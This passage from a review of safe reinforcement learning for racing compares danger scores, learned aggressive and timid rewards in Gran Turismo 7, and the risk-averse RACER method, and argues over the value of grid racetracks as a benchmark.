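The improvement on the hard setting is probably real, since its 95% interval runs from 3 to 22 percentage points, but its size is uncertain. Two sets of networks trained with the same configuration differed by 11.5 points on the four random seeds they shared. Some of the gain may also come from inactivity, since 28.6% of runs with image scores had no collisions and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% of runs without image scores.

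Tetteh and Fleming used FormulaOne's hardest level to test whether the danger score rises before contact. They compared frames from the last 0.04 to 1.6 seconds before contact with other contact-free frames. If the score gave a warning, the frame from shortly before contact should usually score higher. It did so less than half the time at every interval they tried.

The safe-driving score also tended to be lower before contact, as expected if it gave a warning. But relative to the rest of the same run, the drop identified dangerous frames only slightly better than the number of elapsed steps did. The test is therefore stronger evidence against the danger score than against the existence of any visual warning. It also used a different task from the one where safety improved, so it cannot rule out anticipation in MetaDrive.

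The danger score could not have helped much through the penalty. The program averaged the score over all the runs completed in a training period of 20,000 steps, so even a perfect warning would have lost its timing. Removing the score would have changed the penalty by at most 0.0004, so its effect on the penalty does not explain the drop in collisions in MetaDrive.

A low collision cost can also be misleading in FormulaOne, where none of the policies reached a goal in 1,000 test runs. The table gives averages per run for four of the methods.

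| Method | Collision cost | Distance driven | Cost per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no cost limit | 342.0 | 5.69 | 60 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.8 | 3.47 | 25 |
| CPO, another constrained method | 38.9 | 2.23 | 17 |
| PPO-Lagrangian with image scores | 15.7 | 2.31 | 7 |

The policies with the highest costs also drove farthest, and Tetteh and Fleming conclude that low cost largely reflects less movement. This is probably only part of the explanation, because cost fell much faster than distance (last column). A car stuck against a barrier incurs cost on every step without going anywhere, so the cautious policies may also have had lower costs because they got stuck less often.

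The result also depends on the choice of baseline. Of the runs by the PPO-Lagrangian networks in the table, 18.3% were catastrophic, compared with 8.0% for the networks with image scores, but the two groups used different training settings. Two PPO-Lagrangian networks with matching settings had a rate of only 2.5%, which reverses the result.

These policies resemble Gros's Barto-big network, which learned only to avoid walls. Caution can't be the only cause of failure in FormulaOne, since PPO, which has no cost limit, also failed. Its average return was only 1.6 even on the level with no barriers, where collisions aren't penalized, and reaching one goal earns 10. A more likely obstacle is that the car can't detect its goal from the start.

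### Aggressive and timid racing

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* provides a better test of the trade-off between progress and crashes because its cars can finish the race. Human experts watched 79 drives in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 and ranked each car's drives from most aggressive to most timid. The experimenters converted the rankings into 118 ranked pairs of drives and used these pairs to learn two reward weights, one for overtaking and one for collisions.

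| Reward | Weight on overtaking | Collision penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 2.7 | Near 0 |
| Default | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Timid | 0 | 2.4 |

The experimenters then trained new policies with these rewards. Each policy started last, behind 19 game-controlled opponents, and raced for three laps of a 13.6-kilometre circuit. The results are averages over 552 different cars. The default reward appears twice because they picked its most aggressive policies for one comparison and its most timid ones for the other.

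| Average per race | Aggressive reward | Default, aggressive picks | Default, timid picks | Timid reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking attempts | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 24.1 | 9.3 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Times off track | 7.9 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Finishing place | 16.6 | 16.0 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

With the timid reward, the car had significantly fewer collisions than with the default reward but finished about one place lower. With the aggressive reward, it had more than twice as many collisions as with the default but did not attempt more overtakes or finish higher. The proposed explanation is that heavy contact can spin the car and running off the track slows it down. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure how much time the car lost in each collision.

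The experts had ranked drives by aggression rather than by race results, so there was also no particular reason to expect the aggressive policies to finish well. A reward learned from finishing places might have balanced risk and speed differently.

The two default columns use the same reward, but the average number of collisions was 9.3 or 4.4, depending on which policies the experimenters picked. That gap is larger than the one between the default and timid rewards, so the choice of policies can skew a comparison.

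In a separate experiment, the car drove alone, with a reward learned from pairs of drives in which the faster lap was always the better one. One learning method set the weight on progress at about 7, compared with 1 in the default reward. With this reward, the average best lap fell from 276.0 to 270.7 seconds, and the number of cars that failed to finish a lap within 1,800 seconds fell from 5.0 to 1.2 out of 552. So a stronger incentive for speed also made the driving more reliable. However, these failures are closer to timeouts than to crashes in the grid version, so the result does not show that faster cars hit fewer walls.

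### Driving faster with fewer failures

A policy can avoid an action because experience has shown it to be dangerous or because there is too little experience to tell. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) presents a learning method that responds to both. Several networks each predict the distribution of returns from an action instead of a single Q-value. The policy then maximises the average of the worst outcomes, for example the worst 10%, which is called the *conditional value at risk*.

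Suppose five networks predict the return from taking a fast line through a bend. Four predict a certain return of 80, and the fifth predicts an even chance of 80 or −50. Weighting the five equally gives a 10% chance of −50, so the average return is 67 but the average of the worst 10% is −50. A car that maximized the average return would choose the fast line over a slow line with a certain return of 65, but a car that maximized the average of the worst 10% would choose the slow line. If the fifth network also predicted a certain 80 after more driving, the fast line's worst-10% average would rise to 80 and the second car would switch to it.

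RACER also starts with a low speed limit and raises it as the networks become more confident about faster driving. Stachowicz and Levine first tried it on a real one-tenth-scale car on an outdoor figure-of-eight course. During training, the car had two failures, both below 2 metres per second, and reached an average speed of 3.32 metres per second. With ordinary SAC, it had four failures, two of them above 2 metres per second, and reached an average of 2.92. These counts are too small to show that RACER reduces failures. Simulated off-road driving provided much more data, and the table gives averages over five training runs of 250,000 steps each.

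| Method | Rollovers, flat ground | Final speed (m/s) | Rollovers, bumpy ground | Final speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| SAC with an adjusted failure penalty | 273 | 5.93 | 315 | 4.24 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |
| RACER without the rising speed limit | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |
| RACER without the uncertainty measure | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 |

RACER was safer during training and faster at the end. Focusing on the worst 10% of outcomes made the car faster than ignoring risk did, but focusing on the worst 5% or less made it much slower.

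Stachowicz and Levine suggest that fewer failures lead to faster driving because rare, extreme outcomes make it harder for a network to estimate returns. Their table gives only mixed support for this. Without the rising speed limit, the car rolled over about 50% more often but ended up slightly faster. Much of the extra speed may come from something else, such as predicting the full range of returns.

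The rollovers also happened during training, while the grid's crash rates are for finished policies. A method could fail often while learning and still produce a safe policy, so the table does not show how often the final RACER policy would roll over.

### Does caution always cost speed?

A policy on the Pareto front is one that can't be made safer without making it slower. Learned policies usually fall short of the front, so better training can make them both faster and safer. RACER's gains over SAC are consistent with this. Comparing two learned policies therefore can't establish how much speed must be given up for safety, on the grid or elsewhere.

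A crash can slow the car only if the run continues afterwards. In Gros's version of the racetrack, a crash ends the run. In Gran Turismo, the car carries on after contact and loses time. The grid version closest to this is Bonet and Geffner's, where a crashed car stops in its previous cell. From speed 5, it wastes one move on the crash and then takes five moves to cover 15 cells, which it would otherwise have covered in three. The crash therefore adds three moves. An aggressive line that saves one move is slower on average if it ends in a crash more than a third of the time, even with no crash penalty.

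A researcher could test the Gran Turismo explanation on the grid by training the same policies under both crash rules and checking whether aggressive driving loses its advantage only when the car has to continue after a crash.

### The argument over realism

The grid is still worth using mainly because a computer can find the best policy for it. Value iteration took only minutes even on Bonet and Geffner's largest track, and the solution lets a researcher tell crashes caused by bad driving from those caused by a dangerous track. Nobody has a comparable solution for FormulaOne, so it is hard to say how much better its policies could have done.

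Repeating training runs also takes much less computing time on grid maps. One FormulaOne training run of a million steps took Tetteh and Fleming about 19 hours, and their whole study used more than 4,200 hours on graphics processors. Several of their comparisons had only three networks per method, too few for their statistical test to give a p-value below 0.05. Müller trained 510 networks on grid maps. At 19 hours each, 510 FormulaOne runs would take one processor more than a year.

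Failures are also easier to see on the grid, because a researcher can map crash probabilities and Q-values over the whole track. No map of a continuous simulator with dozens of sensor readings would be as complete.

A fair objection is that the grid is too easy. If value iteration solves a track in minutes, driving on it doesn't require a neural network, and a method may succeed only because the track is small. The objection is stronger for planning than for learning, since deep Q-learning failed on Barto-big when every run began at the start line.

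The objection that the grid is too unlike driving is harder to answer. The car on the grid never has to divide grip between braking and steering, and the noise does not depend on how the car drives. A method that ranks first there could lose its lead once slides become more likely at high speed. Success on the grid is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on real cars, but failure can be more informative, especially when the reward causes it. If the reward makes parking the best policy, more realistic tyres would not fix that.

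Continuous control does not necessarily make a task a better test of the trade-off between progress and crashes. The default highway-env car moves smoothly along a curved road among other vehicles, but it cannot choose its speed. The grid is closer to racing in what matters most for this trade-off, because its car can choose how fast to go.
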